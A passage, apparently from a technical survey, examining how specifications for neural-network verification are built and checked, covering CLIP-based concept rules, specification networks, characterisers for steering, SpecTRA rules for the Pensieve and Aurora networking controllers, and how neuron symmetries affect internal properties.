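Before attempting any proofs, the team measured how often the test pictures of each class satisfy that class's predicates. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for predicates with "text", and were similar whether the scores came from CLIP directly or from the ResNet18 through the map. Hu and colleagues found that metallic > tail also had a low rate, even on trucks that the ResNet18 classified correctly.

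For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only predicates that hold on more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. This left 37 specifications for trucks and 32 for cars in their experiments on CLIP itself. "Text" appears on the stronger side of only 12 truck predicates, so at least 23 others must also have missed the 95 per cent threshold.

### The proofs for trucks and cars

The team tried three ways of choosing the box for the ResNet18. In each, the range for an embedding value runs from the smallest to the largest value it takes across a group of pictures.

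| Group of pictures that sets the ranges | Result |
|---|---|
| All pictures that the network assigns to the class | Largest violations |
| Only those that it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every specification |
| Those that satisfy one rule learned with Gopinath and colleagues' method (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller violations overall, and none at all in two truck boxes and one car box |

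A violation here is the largest margin by which the wrong concept can win anywhere in the box. The second row's box lies inside the first, because its pictures are a subset of the first group, so its worst case cannot be worse. The boxes in the third row also lie inside the first. Mangal and colleagues attribute the second row's improvement to the network's being more likely to satisfy the rules when its answer is correct, but the smaller box alone could explain it. A comparison with boxes around random groups of the same size would show whether correctness or the learned rules contributed anything.

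Each of the three boxes without violations contains a single point because its lower and upper limits are equal for all 512 values. A proof for such a box is no stronger than a test on one picture. The other rule-based boxes satisfied some specifications and violated others.

For trucks, rectangular > patterned had the smallest violation, and the team infers that this predicate is likely to hold when the network answers "truck". However, the size of the violation describes the worst point in the box, not how likely the predicate is to hold. A predicate with a large worst-case violation may still hold for every real photograph.

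Mangal and colleagues also used CLIP itself as the classifier, which removes the need for an affine map. They built boxes for each class by letting each embedding value differ from its average over the class's training pictures by up to 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample to every specification in every box. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

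These boxes may contain few real pictures. If the 512 values varied independently and followed the normal distribution, about one picture in 20 billion would fall within two standard deviations of the mean on all of them. The values are related to one another, so the true share is higher, but this also means that a box contains many combinations that never occur. The team generated pictures from the average embedding for cars, and they look recognisably like cars. This supports the choice of the box's centre but is not evidence about the corners, where a linear solver tends to find its worst cases.

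### A plane that became a ship

Two pictures in the case study show that the map doesn't always reproduce CLIP's embedding. CLIP correctly classifies the first picture as a plane, but the ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. After the map converts the ResNet18's embedding, the closest class caption is also "ship". CLIP correctly classifies the second picture as a ship, but the ResNet18 and its converted embedding both give "frog".

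A proof of "predict(ship) ⇒ wet > wings" for a box that contains the first picture's embedding would establish that the head's answer agrees with the concepts in the encoder's output. It would not reveal that the encoder had confused a plane with a ship, because that error affects both sides of the rule. The first picture shows a plane, but the network answers "ship" and the converted embedding resembles a ship, so "wet" can outscore "wings" and the rule can hold.

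Mangal and colleagues accept that the alignment is imperfect and argue that the map needs statistical validation in any case. The map is also useful as a measure of what the network has encoded, rather than what the picture shows, and Hu and colleagues used it this way to locate errors. The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test pictures, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these, the converted embedding also led to a wrong label, so they attributed the error to the encoder. For the other 84, it led to the right label, so they attributed the error to the head.

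They checked the method by damaging the network on purpose. After they randomised two neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 of 4,676 errors to the encoder. After they damaged the final layer, it attributed 4,571 of 4,672 to the head. But when they damaged only the third of the encoder's four groups of blocks, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head.

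Deliberate attacks expose the same weakness in the rules. Hu and colleagues altered the test pictures slightly, by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, until the ResNet18 misclassified every one. The pictures it misclassified as trucks satisfied most of the truck predicates. A rule such as "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > wings" therefore offers little protection against this attack, which changes the concept scores along with the label.

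The full set of concept comparisons can still be used to detect altered pictures. Hu and colleagues compared each picture's pattern of 324 comparisons with typical patterns for clean and altered pictures. This detected 68 per cent of the pictures altered by that attack and accepted 79 per cent of the clean ones. The results for ordinary misclassifications are unclear, because the paper reports a detection rate of 16 per cent overall but at least 50 per cent for every class, so the overall rate can't be an average of the class rates.

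### A second network inside the formula

In 2022 Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a separate network to recognise the concept. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network that detects stop signs. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

The network g is called a specification network, and the approach is called neuro-symbolic because it combines networks with logic. In the approach's language, NESAL, a property has a precondition on the inputs, a list of which network processes which input, and a postcondition. In the stop sign example, the precondition is that f and g receive the same picture.

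Because g takes the picture as input and not f's neurons, engineers can replace f without changing the formula or the meaning of "stop sign". Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish specification networks as references.

The approach assumes that g is correct on every input the verifier may consider, including unrealistic ones. The verifier searches for any x on which g detects a stop sign and f doesn't brake. It may find random noise that g misclassifies as a stop sign, in which case the error is in g rather than f.

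Xie and colleagues partly address this problem by adding an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct familiar inputs better than strange ones, so the formula can restrict the rule to inputs whose reconstruction is close to the original. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two counterexamples found with this restriction looked much more like digits than those found without it, which were often noise. But the restriction also makes the proof depend on another trained network.

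Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on images of digits and German traffic signs. On the digits, their verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which timed out. On the traffic signs, it always proved the property "if g detects class c, then f answers c". Xie and colleagues believe these proofs are vacuous. They had shrunk the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and g probably never detected its class. They could have settled this with one more query, asking the verifier for any input on which g answers "yes".

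The verifier must analyse both networks from the pixels onwards, so the networks had to be small, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons each. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) groups this work with solver-based methods that cannot handle large inputs and networks, and computes bounds instead. Such properties have become easier to express, because Xie and colleagues had to modify the verifier Marabou to accept more than one network, while the new version of VNN-LIB from Roy and colleagues lets a user declare both networks, f and g, in the same query.

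### A characteriser on a late layer

Cheng and colleagues had used a third construction for the Audi network, which calculates the next point and direction for a car to follow. People label pictures according to whether the road bends right. The team then trains a small network, the characteriser, to predict these labels from the values of the neurons in one of the steering network's last layers. The verifier searches for neuron values in that layer for which the characteriser predicts a right bend and the steering network's output directs the car far to the left. As with Con_spec, the verifier can leave out all the earlier layers.

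The search covers only neuron values within limits observed on training data, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. A monitor in the car has to check that the values stay within these limits, because the proof doesn't apply outside them. Separate ranges for each neuron were too loose, so in some cases the team also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. Mangal and colleagues' boxes don't limit these differences.

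The proof assumes that the characteriser is right on every possible picture, whether or not it was in the training set. The characteriser may be wrong, as Cheng and colleagues recognise, and the proof does not cover pictures that show a right bend but for which it answers "no". They therefore reduce the claim to a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability of such a picture.

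This figure can be misleading because γ is a share of all pictures, not just those with right bends. If 2 per cent of pictures show a sharp right bend and the characteriser misses half of them, γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee is 99 per cent, even though the proof leaves out half of the situations it was meant to cover.

With these conditions, the team proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight ahead, and suspect that the network itself is the reason. For some other concepts, they couldn't build a useful characteriser. The one for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need.

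| | Con_spec with CLIP | Specification network | Characteriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept score | The tested network's embedding, converted to CLIP's | The picture | A late layer of the tested network |
| Examples labelled with the concept | None | Needed to train the second network | Needed to train the characteriser |
| Main assumption | The converted scores agree with human judgement | The second network is right on every input the verifier considers | The characteriser is right on every picture, and the layer retains the concept |
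| After replacing the tested network | Fit a new map | Keep the second network | Train a new characteriser |
| What the verifier analyses | The head and the map | Both networks in full | The late layers and the characteriser |

Rules can also refer to a compressed description of an image. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers the requirement that a controller always predict "right" if the image indicates a right turn. The paper's specifications set ranges for learned latent variables, the short list of numbers that a network uses to represent an image. A proof over these ranges establishes the requirement only if the ranges correspond to right turns.

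### Searching for violations and erasing concepts

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) objects to parts of all three constructions. It argues that CLIP's text can be ambiguous and imprecise for similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon, and that simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers than the one Mangal and colleagues used. It also objects that separate specification networks need extra training, and that a characteriser for a whole situation doesn't break it down into its component concepts.

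One method uses linear probes, which calculate a concept's score as a weighted sum of the activations in a hidden layer. With probes for "red" and "octagonal", one can write the rule "red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign". The method then searches for a small change to a picture that breaks the rule, rather than for a proof that the rule holds. The network is retrained on the pictures this search finds.

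This search can find faults that an ordinary attack, which searches only for a changed label, would miss. For example, a slightly altered picture violates the rule "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign" if the network still labels it "stop sign" but the probe no longer detects an octagon.

Dankworth and colleagues tested whether retraining stops networks from relying on irrelevant cues. They pasted a small coloured rectangle into the traffic-sign pictures, different for each class, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. They scored the networks with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. One vision transformer scored 0.132 before retraining, 0.926 after retraining on ordinary attacks and 0.939 after retraining on rule violations. As a control, they retrained it on pictures altered to satisfy the rules better, and it scored 0.925. Most of the improvement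 therefore came from retraining on altered pictures of any kind, and the rules added about 0.01.

Dankworth and colleagues also applied a rule to a language model that detects vulnerable code. They fitted probes to the model for five memory-safety concepts, and the rule states which combinations of these concepts make code vulnerable. Retraining on violations of the rule raised F1 from 0.569 to 0.587, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

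They decided against using the share of satisfied rules as their main measure of success. If a probe never detects "octagonal", the network satisfies every rule that begins with "octagonal", even if the network relies entirely on the coloured rectangle. A high share may also reflect only a correlation between the concepts and the label, so it doesn't show that the network uses the concepts.

To address this second problem, Canizales and colleagues convert a picture's embedding to CLIP's space, erase chosen concepts, convert the result back and run the head on it. They then look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all others are erased, and minimal sets whose erasure changes the answer. For satellite pictures and the RIVAL-10 classes, ten or fewer such sets covered all the pictures in most of the groups they studied.

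Checking every combination of concepts would take far too long, so the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. Under this assumption, a single run of the head shows whether a set of concepts is sufficient.

Some of the sets make little sense. For satellite pictures that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, the five sets that covered the most pictures included one containing only "fairy" and another containing only "coal". The classifier may rely on something irrelevant, or the direction for "fairy" may not represent fairies. The cause is also uncertain for VGG19, another image classifier, which had the lowest share of plausible sets. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the maps to and from CLIP may be responsible, rather than the network's own logic.

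Checking a model that writes its findings in words doesn't require a map from neurons to concepts. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks models that write reports on medical images. A program translates a report's findings into logical statements, and a solver checks whether the diagnoses follow from them under a fixed set of clinical rules. A language model drafted the rules from medical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them. The same rules can be used with any model that writes such reports. But the check covers only the step from findings to diagnosis, so a report can pass even if it describes a shadow that isn't in the image.

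## Specifications derived from older algorithms

Some networks replace hand-written algorithms that were used for years, and rules about inputs and outputs can be derived from the old algorithms' decisions. Chaudhary and colleagues call such an algorithm a reference, and their program SpecTRA (Specifications from Trustworthy Reference Algorithms) turns recordings of its decisions into specifications. They assume that years of use and testing have built expert knowledge into the references, so the references can be used in place of an expert when nobody can say directly which outputs are correct.

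### Two networks and the algorithms they replace

The first task is choosing the picture quality of a video stream. The player downloads the video in four-second chunks and stores them in a buffer until it plays them. Before each download, it picks one of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and the picture freezes if the buffer runs empty.

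Pensieve is a network trained to make this choice by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out decisions and receives a numerical reward. Pensieve's reward favours high bitrates and penalises freezes and frequent changes of quality. Its inputs are the last bitrate, the amount of video in the buffer, the download times and speeds of recent chunks, the possible sizes of the next chunk and the number of chunks left.

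SpecTRA uses two reference algorithms for this task. The buffer-based algorithm picks a higher bitrate when more video is stored. Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the download speed and picks the bitrates that would work best if the forecast were right.

The second task is congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data over a network. Sending too fast fills up queues along the route and loses packets, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora, also trained by reinforcement learning, decides from recent values of three measurements:

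- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far;
- the latency gradient, which shows whether the delay is rising or falling;
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived.

The network outputs a single number. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The reference algorithms are BBR and Cubic, which are built into operating systems.

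### The earlier hand-written rules

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues had already written rules for both networks. Each decision affects the next inputs, so most of their rules concern sequences of decisions. Their program, whiRL, joins k copies of the network into one larger network and requires each copy's inputs to follow from the previous copy's inputs and decision. It then passes the result to the verifier Marabou.

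One rule requires Pensieve to eventually stop choosing the lowest bitrate if at least four seconds of video are stored and every recent chunk took less than four seconds to download. The network violated this rule at every sequence length from 2 to 8. Another rule requires it to eventually stop choosing anything above the lowest bitrate if only one chunk is stored and downloads take longer than four seconds. The verifier found no counterexample to this rule at the same lengths. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve learned to lower the bitrate in poor conditions but not to raise it in good ones because its reward penalises freezes so heavily.

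The specification for Aurora defines excellent conditions as latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01, latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and sending ratios of exactly 1. The network should eventually raise its sending rate under these conditions, but the verifier found a case in which it keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. These results apply to a variant retrained with ReLU, because Marabou could not handle the smooth hyperbolic tangent function in Aurora's neurons.

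Eliyahu and colleagues admit that limits such as 0.01 are "fairly ad hoc". Their rules also cover only extreme situations, where the right decision is obvious. SpecTRA is meant to find rules for the situations in between.

### From recorded decisions to rules

SpecTRA works in six steps from a fixed set of recordings, so it doesn't need the source code of the reference algorithms or the ability to run them on chosen inputs.

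1. Collect the references' decisions. For streaming, the team ran both algorithms on the 128 recordings of network conditions used to train Pensieve. For congestion control, they took existing logs of BBR and Cubic.
2. Divide the input space into cells. The streaming rules use four inputs, which are the buffer level and the last three download times. Cutting each into 100 equal parts gives 100 million cells. The congestion rules use twelve inputs (three measurements at four moments), each cut into 50 parts.
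3. Keep the cells that contain enough decisions from every reference.
4. For each remaining cell, list every output that any reference chose there. Keep the cell if the list leaves out at least one possible output.
5. Take each set of outputs up to a maximum size, find the cells whose outputs all belong to that set, and group neighbouring cells into clusters. The clustering method, DBSCAN, looks for dense groups and ignores isolated cells.
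6. Draw the smallest box around each cluster. The sides of the box become the precondition, one interval per input, and the outputs from the cluster's cells become the postcondition.

Suppose the buffer-based algorithm always chose 300 kbps in one cell, while MPC sometimes chose 300 and sometimes 750. The list is then {300, 750}, which leaves out four bitrates, so SpecTRA keeps the cell. If the two algorithms had together chosen all six bitrates, SpecTRA would discard the cell as uninformative.

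The lists combine the choices of all references, so a bad decision by one reference makes a rule more permissive, and a good decision that none of them made is forbidden. Adding a reference can only lengthen the lists, so Chaudhary and colleagues expect fewer usable cells with more references and use just two per task.

They state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let Γ be the set of cells that survive step 4, S a single rule, and Ψ the whole set of rules.

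- The representation of a rule, Rep(S), is the share of the cells in Γ that lie inside its box.
- The coverage of the set, Cov(Ψ), is the share of the cells in Γ that lie inside at least one box.
- The volume of the set, Vol(Ψ), is the sum of the volumes of all the boxes, where a box's volume is the product of the lengths of its sides.

The problem is then to

minimise Vol(Ψ)
subject to Cov(Ψ) ≥ τ_cov, and for every rule S in Ψ, Rep(S) ≥ τ_rep and S allows at most τ_max outputs.

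High representation keeps the number of rules small, and high coverage keeps the set from omitting much of what the references do. Volume matters because a box around a cluster usually also encloses cells outside the cluster. Some of these cells contain no recordings, and in others a reference may have produced an output that the rule forbids.

Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so the clustering finds an approximate answer in less than 30 seconds for either task. For streaming, each rule had to contain at least 1 per cent of the cells in Γ and could allow up to five of the six bitrates. The clustering produced 30 rules for streaming and one for congestion control.

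### A rule for a nearly empty buffer

One of the streaming rules reads:

- the buffer holds 4.0 to 5.0 seconds of video;
- the last download took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds;
- the one before it took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds;
- the one before that took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds;
- then the bitrate must be 300 or 750 kbps.

An example shows why this is sensible. Suppose the last chunk had a bitrate of 750 kbps and took 5 seconds to arrive. It contained 4 × 750 = 3,000 kilobits, so the connection delivered 600 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 300 kbps chunk arrives in 2 seconds, well before the buffer is empty. A 1200 kbps chunk contains 4,800 kilobits and takes 8 seconds, so the video would freeze for at least 3 seconds.

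But the rule doesn't account for the bitrate of earlier chunks, and a download time shows how fast the connection is only if the chunk's size is known. Suppose the last three chunks all had the highest bitrate, 4300 kbps, so that each contained 17,200 kilobits. They took 6, 5 and 3.5 seconds to download, in that order, and the buffer holds 4.5 seconds of video. The precondition holds, so the rule forbids a bitrate of 1200 kbps. But that bitrate is safe, because even the slowest download ran at about 2,870 kilobits per second, and at that speed a 1200 kbps chunk would arrive in 1.7 seconds. Pensieve receives the last bitrate and the recent download speeds as inputs, so it could detect such cases.

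The exact limits also deserve little weight, because the download-time limits in all 30 rules fall on a grid with steps of about 1.3 seconds, evidently the width of the cells. The 2.8-second limit is the edge of a cell, not a threshold at which either algorithm changes its decision.

Another rule covers a fuller buffer. If the buffer holds 10.9 to 12.3 seconds, the last download took 4.1 to 7.9 seconds, and the two before it took 1.5 to 6.6 and 1.5 to 5.4 seconds, the bitrate must not be 300 kbps, the lowest available. The hand-written rule against the lowest bitrate did not apply here because it required every download to take less than four seconds. The new rule applies despite the slow last download because the larger reserve makes up for it.

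Chaudhary and colleagues intend the 30 rules to apply together, and some look absurd on their own. One allows 300, 750 and 2850 kbps but not 1200 or 1850. Two very broad rules restrict what the others allow. The broadest applies to any buffer level from 4 to 14.8 seconds, with download times from 0.2 to 11.8 seconds, and forbids only 4300 kbps. The second covers the same download times, extends to a buffer of 10.9 seconds, and forbids 2850 kbps. Where both broad rules apply, the first example's permission for 2850 kbps has no effect, leaving only 300 and 750. An expert who reviewed the rules one at a time would waste effort objecting to permissions that another rule already overrides.

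### How well the rules fit the recordings

Chaudhary and colleagues compared SpecTRA's rules with the hand-written ones on recordings that SpecTRA had not used. They measured support, which here means the share of recorded inputs that satisfy at least one rule's precondition, and confidence, the share of those inputs for which the decision obeys every rule that applies.

| Decisions by | Support, SpecTRA | Confidence, SpecTRA | Support, hand-written | Confidence, hand-written |
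|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| MPC | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Pensieve, small | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Pensieve, original size | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Pensieve, large | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| BBR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Aurora, original | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The new rules apply to far more of the references' decisions, but the comparison puts the older rules at a disadvantage because most of them required something to happen eventually. To measure them on single decisions, Chaudhary and colleagues changed "should eventually stop choosing the lowest bitrate" to "must not choose the lowest bitrate now", which Eliyahu and colleagues never required.

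The streaming support figures also depend entirely on one weak rule, the one with the broadest box. The boxes of the other 29 rules all lie inside it, so support is the share of decisions that fall in that box. For the buffer-based algorithm, a support of 0.96 means that the rules excluded at least the highest bitrate in 96 per cent of its decisions, but not necessarily that they narrowed the choice to two or three.

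For Pensieve, the same box contains only 13 to 26 per cent of the decisions, probably because the network usually keeps more than 14.8 seconds of video in its buffer. None of the rules applies when the buffer is that full. The rules cover conditions that the older algorithms encountered constantly but that the network mostly avoids.

MPC's confidence of 0.87 means that it breaks the rules in 13 per cent of the decisions they cover, even though it is one of the two algorithms they came from. The figure is the same on the recordings SpecTRA learned from, so unfamiliar conditions don't explain the violations. The boxes probably enclose cells in which MPC chose a bitrate that the rule forbids. The buffer-based algorithm almost never breaks a rule, so the rules describe its behaviour better than MPC's.

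### What the verifier found

The team gave each rule to α,β-CROWN with a limit of ten minutes, using three sizes of Pensieve.

| Network | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, original size | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

No version satisfies the whole set. The same networks still have a confidence of 0.97 or more because confidence reflects typical decisions, whereas verification depends on the worst one.

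Some of these violations may involve conditions that can't occur. The rules restrict only four of Pensieve's inputs, and the team's queries let every other input vary over the range seen in the recordings. But the inputs depend on each other, because a chunk's size equals its download time multiplied by its download speed. The paper mentions no constraint that enforces this, so a counterexample could combine a small chunk, a fast connection and a slow download. Eliyahu and colleagues had noticed this dependence and avoided the problem by fixing one of the linked inputs.

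Chaudhary and colleagues examine two violations by the large network in detail. They found them with a standard attack method instead of the verifier.

In one case, the buffer is well filled and only the most recent download was slow, but the network chooses 300 kbps where the buffer-based algorithm would choose 1850 kbps. Only one of the 30 rules forbids 300 kbps, so the buffer must be holding between 10.9 and 12.3 seconds of video. The network's choice lowers picture quality but doesn't risk a freeze, and a cautious engineer might tolerate it after a sudden slowdown.

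In the other counterexample, the buffer holds a single chunk and the last download was slow, but the network chooses 4300 kbps, where the buffer-based algorithm would choose 300. This is a real fault if that download took longer than the four seconds in the buffer. No earlier chunk can have had a higher bitrate, so at the same download speed the new chunk will take roughly as long or longer, and the video will freeze. We don't need to know the earlier bitrate to show this, so this counterexample is much stronger than a violation of the rule worked through above.

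### The single congestion rule

SpecTRA produced one rule for Aurora. Its precondition is a large box that includes latency ratios from 1.0 to 1.88 and sending ratios from 0 to 17.18 at each of the last four moments. Aurora's output can be any number, so SpecTRA recorded only whether a decision raised the rate, lowered it or left it unchanged. The postcondition allows raising and lowering, so the rule forbids only leaving the rate unchanged.

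Aurora's perfect confidence on this rule is no achievement, because a network that outputs arbitrary decimal numbers almost never outputs exactly zero, the value that leaves the rate unchanged. BBR and Cubic, the algorithms the rule was derived from, do leave the rate unchanged, and they follow the rule less well than Aurora, breaking it in about a fifth of the test decisions it covers.

α,β-CROWN timed out on all three versions of Aurora. Chaudhary and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule is challenging for current verifiers, but there is a simpler way to settle it. Aurora's output changes continuously with its inputs. Suppose the output is positive at one point in the box and negative at another. Along the straight line between the two points, which stays inside the box, the output must pass through zero, and there the network breaks the rule. A network can satisfy the rule only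 by always raising the rate or always lowering it throughout the box, which contains nearly all of Aurora's recorded decisions. No useful controller behaves like that. (Rounding can let the computed output jump over exact zero, which may be one reason the verifier found no counterexample.)

The rule became impossible to satisfy when SpecTRA reduced a continuous output to three categories. A better rule would allow small changes and forbid large ones in the wrong direction, but SpecTRA could not have derived it from its records of BBR's and Cubic's decisions.

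### Do the rules outlast the network?

Chaudhary and colleagues contrast SpecTRA's rules with activation patterns, writing that the rules "can generalize beyond the target neural networks" and that people can check them against domain knowledge.

The first claim is right in that the formulas don't depend on a particular network. The team checked three versions of Pensieve against the same 30 rules, and could have done the same with a fourth network of a completely different design. They suggest using the rules to compare networks. If two perform equally well, the one that also satisfies the rules is closer to what developers expect.

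The verification results show that this doesn't make the rules true of other networks. The rules also depend on the service, so a streaming company with two-second chunks or eight bitrates would have to record the references' decisions again and generate new rules. The full list in the paper's appendix gives buffer levels and download times divided by ten, so "0.4 to 0.5" means 4 to 5 seconds.

The second claim also holds up, though not entirely in the rules' favour, because someone who knows how streaming works can see both why the rule for a nearly empty buffer is sensible and what it leaves out. Nobody could do the same with a list of 480 neuron states. But the paper's only evidence that the rules match intuition is its own interpretation of a few of them. The abstract of a 2025 workshop version, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Networking Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues),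 replaces the remark about matching intuition with the claim that the rules help with verification and reveal unknown weaknesses.

### When the network should disagree

Engineers replace an algorithm to get a better one, and a better one must sometimes make different decisions. A rule that forbids any decision that neither reference algorithm made may forbid the improvement.

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues randomly assigned viewers of a real streaming service to different algorithms, covering 63,508 users and 38.6 years of video. They found that sophisticated or machine-learned schemes had difficulty beating simple buffer-based control, even when those schemes had done well in simulated networks. This supports treating the buffer-based algorithm as a sensible standard. However, in the same experiment they outperformed the older schemes by combining classical control with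 a learned prediction of download times, and a specification should not rule out the decisions that produced this gain.

Chaudhary and colleagues reply that their rules are "guidance rather than strict requirements". They say a network should imitate some of the references' behaviour and avoid the rest, and that expectations may shift as conditions change. This is reasonable, but it weakens their conclusion that the violations indicate the Pensieve models "may not be trustworthy for practical usage". If a rule is only guidance, a violation shows that the network behaves differently from the older algorithms, and somebody still has to decide which is right. That is easy for the highest bitrate with a nearly empty buffer, but less clear for the lowest bitrate with a well-filled one. Beyond these two cases, the paper gives only counts of violations.

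The rules might be more useful for choosing which disagreements to examine, because they identify cases where the network chose an action that two algorithms built on different principles both ruled out.

### Rules without a reference algorithm

In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) object that SpecTRA can't help with tasks for which no older algorithm exists. Their program instead fits a decision tree to labelled data and turns each path through the tree into a rule that gives an allowed range of outputs for a box of inputs. Unlike Gopinath and colleagues' trees, which test neurons, this tree tests inputs, so its rules don't depend on a particular network.

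One task is to predict the speed of a wireless connection from its last four values. People had written rules for this, such as "if the speed has risen steadily, the next value continues the trend".

| | Share of covered data that obeys the rules | Share of data covered (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 89.6% | 38.9% |
| AutoSpec | 71.9% | nearly 100% |

AutoSpec's rules cover almost all the data, but more than a quarter of the correct answers break them, so a network that predicted every speed correctly would fail the specification. Recall here counts only data that obey the rules or lie outside all of them.

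Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each rule, but it is weaker than it sounds because they define a rule's accuracy as the share of all data that don't violate it. An input outside the rule's box can't violate the rule, so it counts towards the rule's accuracy. A rule that covers 1 per cent of the data and is always wrong has an accuracy of 99 per cent. This is why all of AutoSpec's rules for steering radio beams pass the team's test of the guarantee, even though only 43 per cent of the data obey them.

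Perception contracts resemble SpecTRA's specifications in that a program generates them for a network, but the method needs an oracle it can query on inputs of its choice. Chaudhary and colleagues consider this impractical for their tasks, where a reference may be embedded in an operating system with only its logs available.

Other projects enforce rules during training or use. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* alternates between training a network and verifying it until it satisfies rules written by the user. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* learns rules from network measurements, filters out the meaningless ones, and uses a solver to make a language model's output obey the rest. A wrong rule matters more when it is enforced, because the network cannot then depart from it.

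More recent work on Pensieve and Aurora has returned to rules written by experts, but these rules don't require anyone to know the best decision. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Zangooei, Weil and colleagues compare two runs of the same network. Under one of their rules, if the measured download speed rises slightly and nothing else changes, Pensieve must not lower the bitrate by three or more of its six levels. An expert has to supply only the input, the direction and the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues describe similar rules for bitrate networks in the 2026 verification competition. These rules bound the networks' prediction error and require monotonicity.

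These rules hold download times fixed, but in a real stream a faster connection also shortens them. A network that always chose 300 kbps would also satisfy the rules perfectly, a problem Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge for such properties in general. That network would violate SpecTRA's rule against choosing the lowest bitrate when the buffer is fuller.

Two sizes of Pensieve earned nearly the same reward, but the smaller one, with about 27,000 parameters instead of 103,000, produced roughly 45 per cent fewer timeouts on the download-speed rule. Most queries had an answer when each input was limited to the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but many more timed out on the full range. Some violations remained at the end of training.

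For Aurora, they asked whether a small change in the measurements could turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. Requiring both to be clear avoids the problem at exactly zero that makes SpecTRA's congestion rule unsatisfiable. Three verifiers each proved that no such reversal occurs within the middle 70 per cent of each input's range. Over the full range, one verifier found reversals for all three properties tested, and the other two timed out.

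Zangooei and colleagues also point out that their method could search for inputs on which a network and a safe baseline policy make very different decisions. This would use a reference algorithm directly, without cells, clusters or boxes, and avoid the errors that come from enclosing too much. But the verifier would need the reference in a form it can analyse, whereas SpecTRA needs only a log of what the reference did.

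## What becomes of an internal property when the network changes

After verifying a network, engineers often compress it to fit a smaller chip, fine-tune it on new data, retrain it from scratch or replace it with a different design. They can check the same input-output rule on each new network. A rule about neurons is harder to reuse, because the new network may have no neuron that responds to the same inputs. Even exchanging two neurons in the air conditioner's network, which changed none of its outputs, made a proved rule about its neurons false.

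### Different weights, the same function

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one term to the output:

y = a1·ReLU(w1·x + b1) + … + an·ReLU(wn·x + bn).

Here w1 and b1 are the first neuron's incoming weights and bias, and a1 is its outgoing weight. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls permutation symmetry. This symmetry holds for any hidden layer, whatever function the neurons apply. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 × 255 × … × 1 equivalent orderings, a number with 507 digits. Training starts from random weights, so no ordering is more likely than another, and neuron 17 of one network is no more likely to match neuron 17 of a separately trained network than any other neuron in that layer.

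ReLU networks have a second symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). This symmetry fails for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

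Scaling never turns a neuron on or off, since αz is above zero exactly when z is, so on/off patterns survive it. But a rule that uses a threshold can become false. In the original air conditioner, "if h1 > 1, then y > 1" is true. Now multiply h1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. With the room at 22.5 degrees and the dial at 22, h1 is 5 but y is still 0.5, so the rule is false. The thresholds that Prophecy learns for hidden neurons must therefore be rescaled along with the network.

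Renaming and rescaling neurons is not always enough to translate a rule. The following network also computes x1 − x2 for every input:

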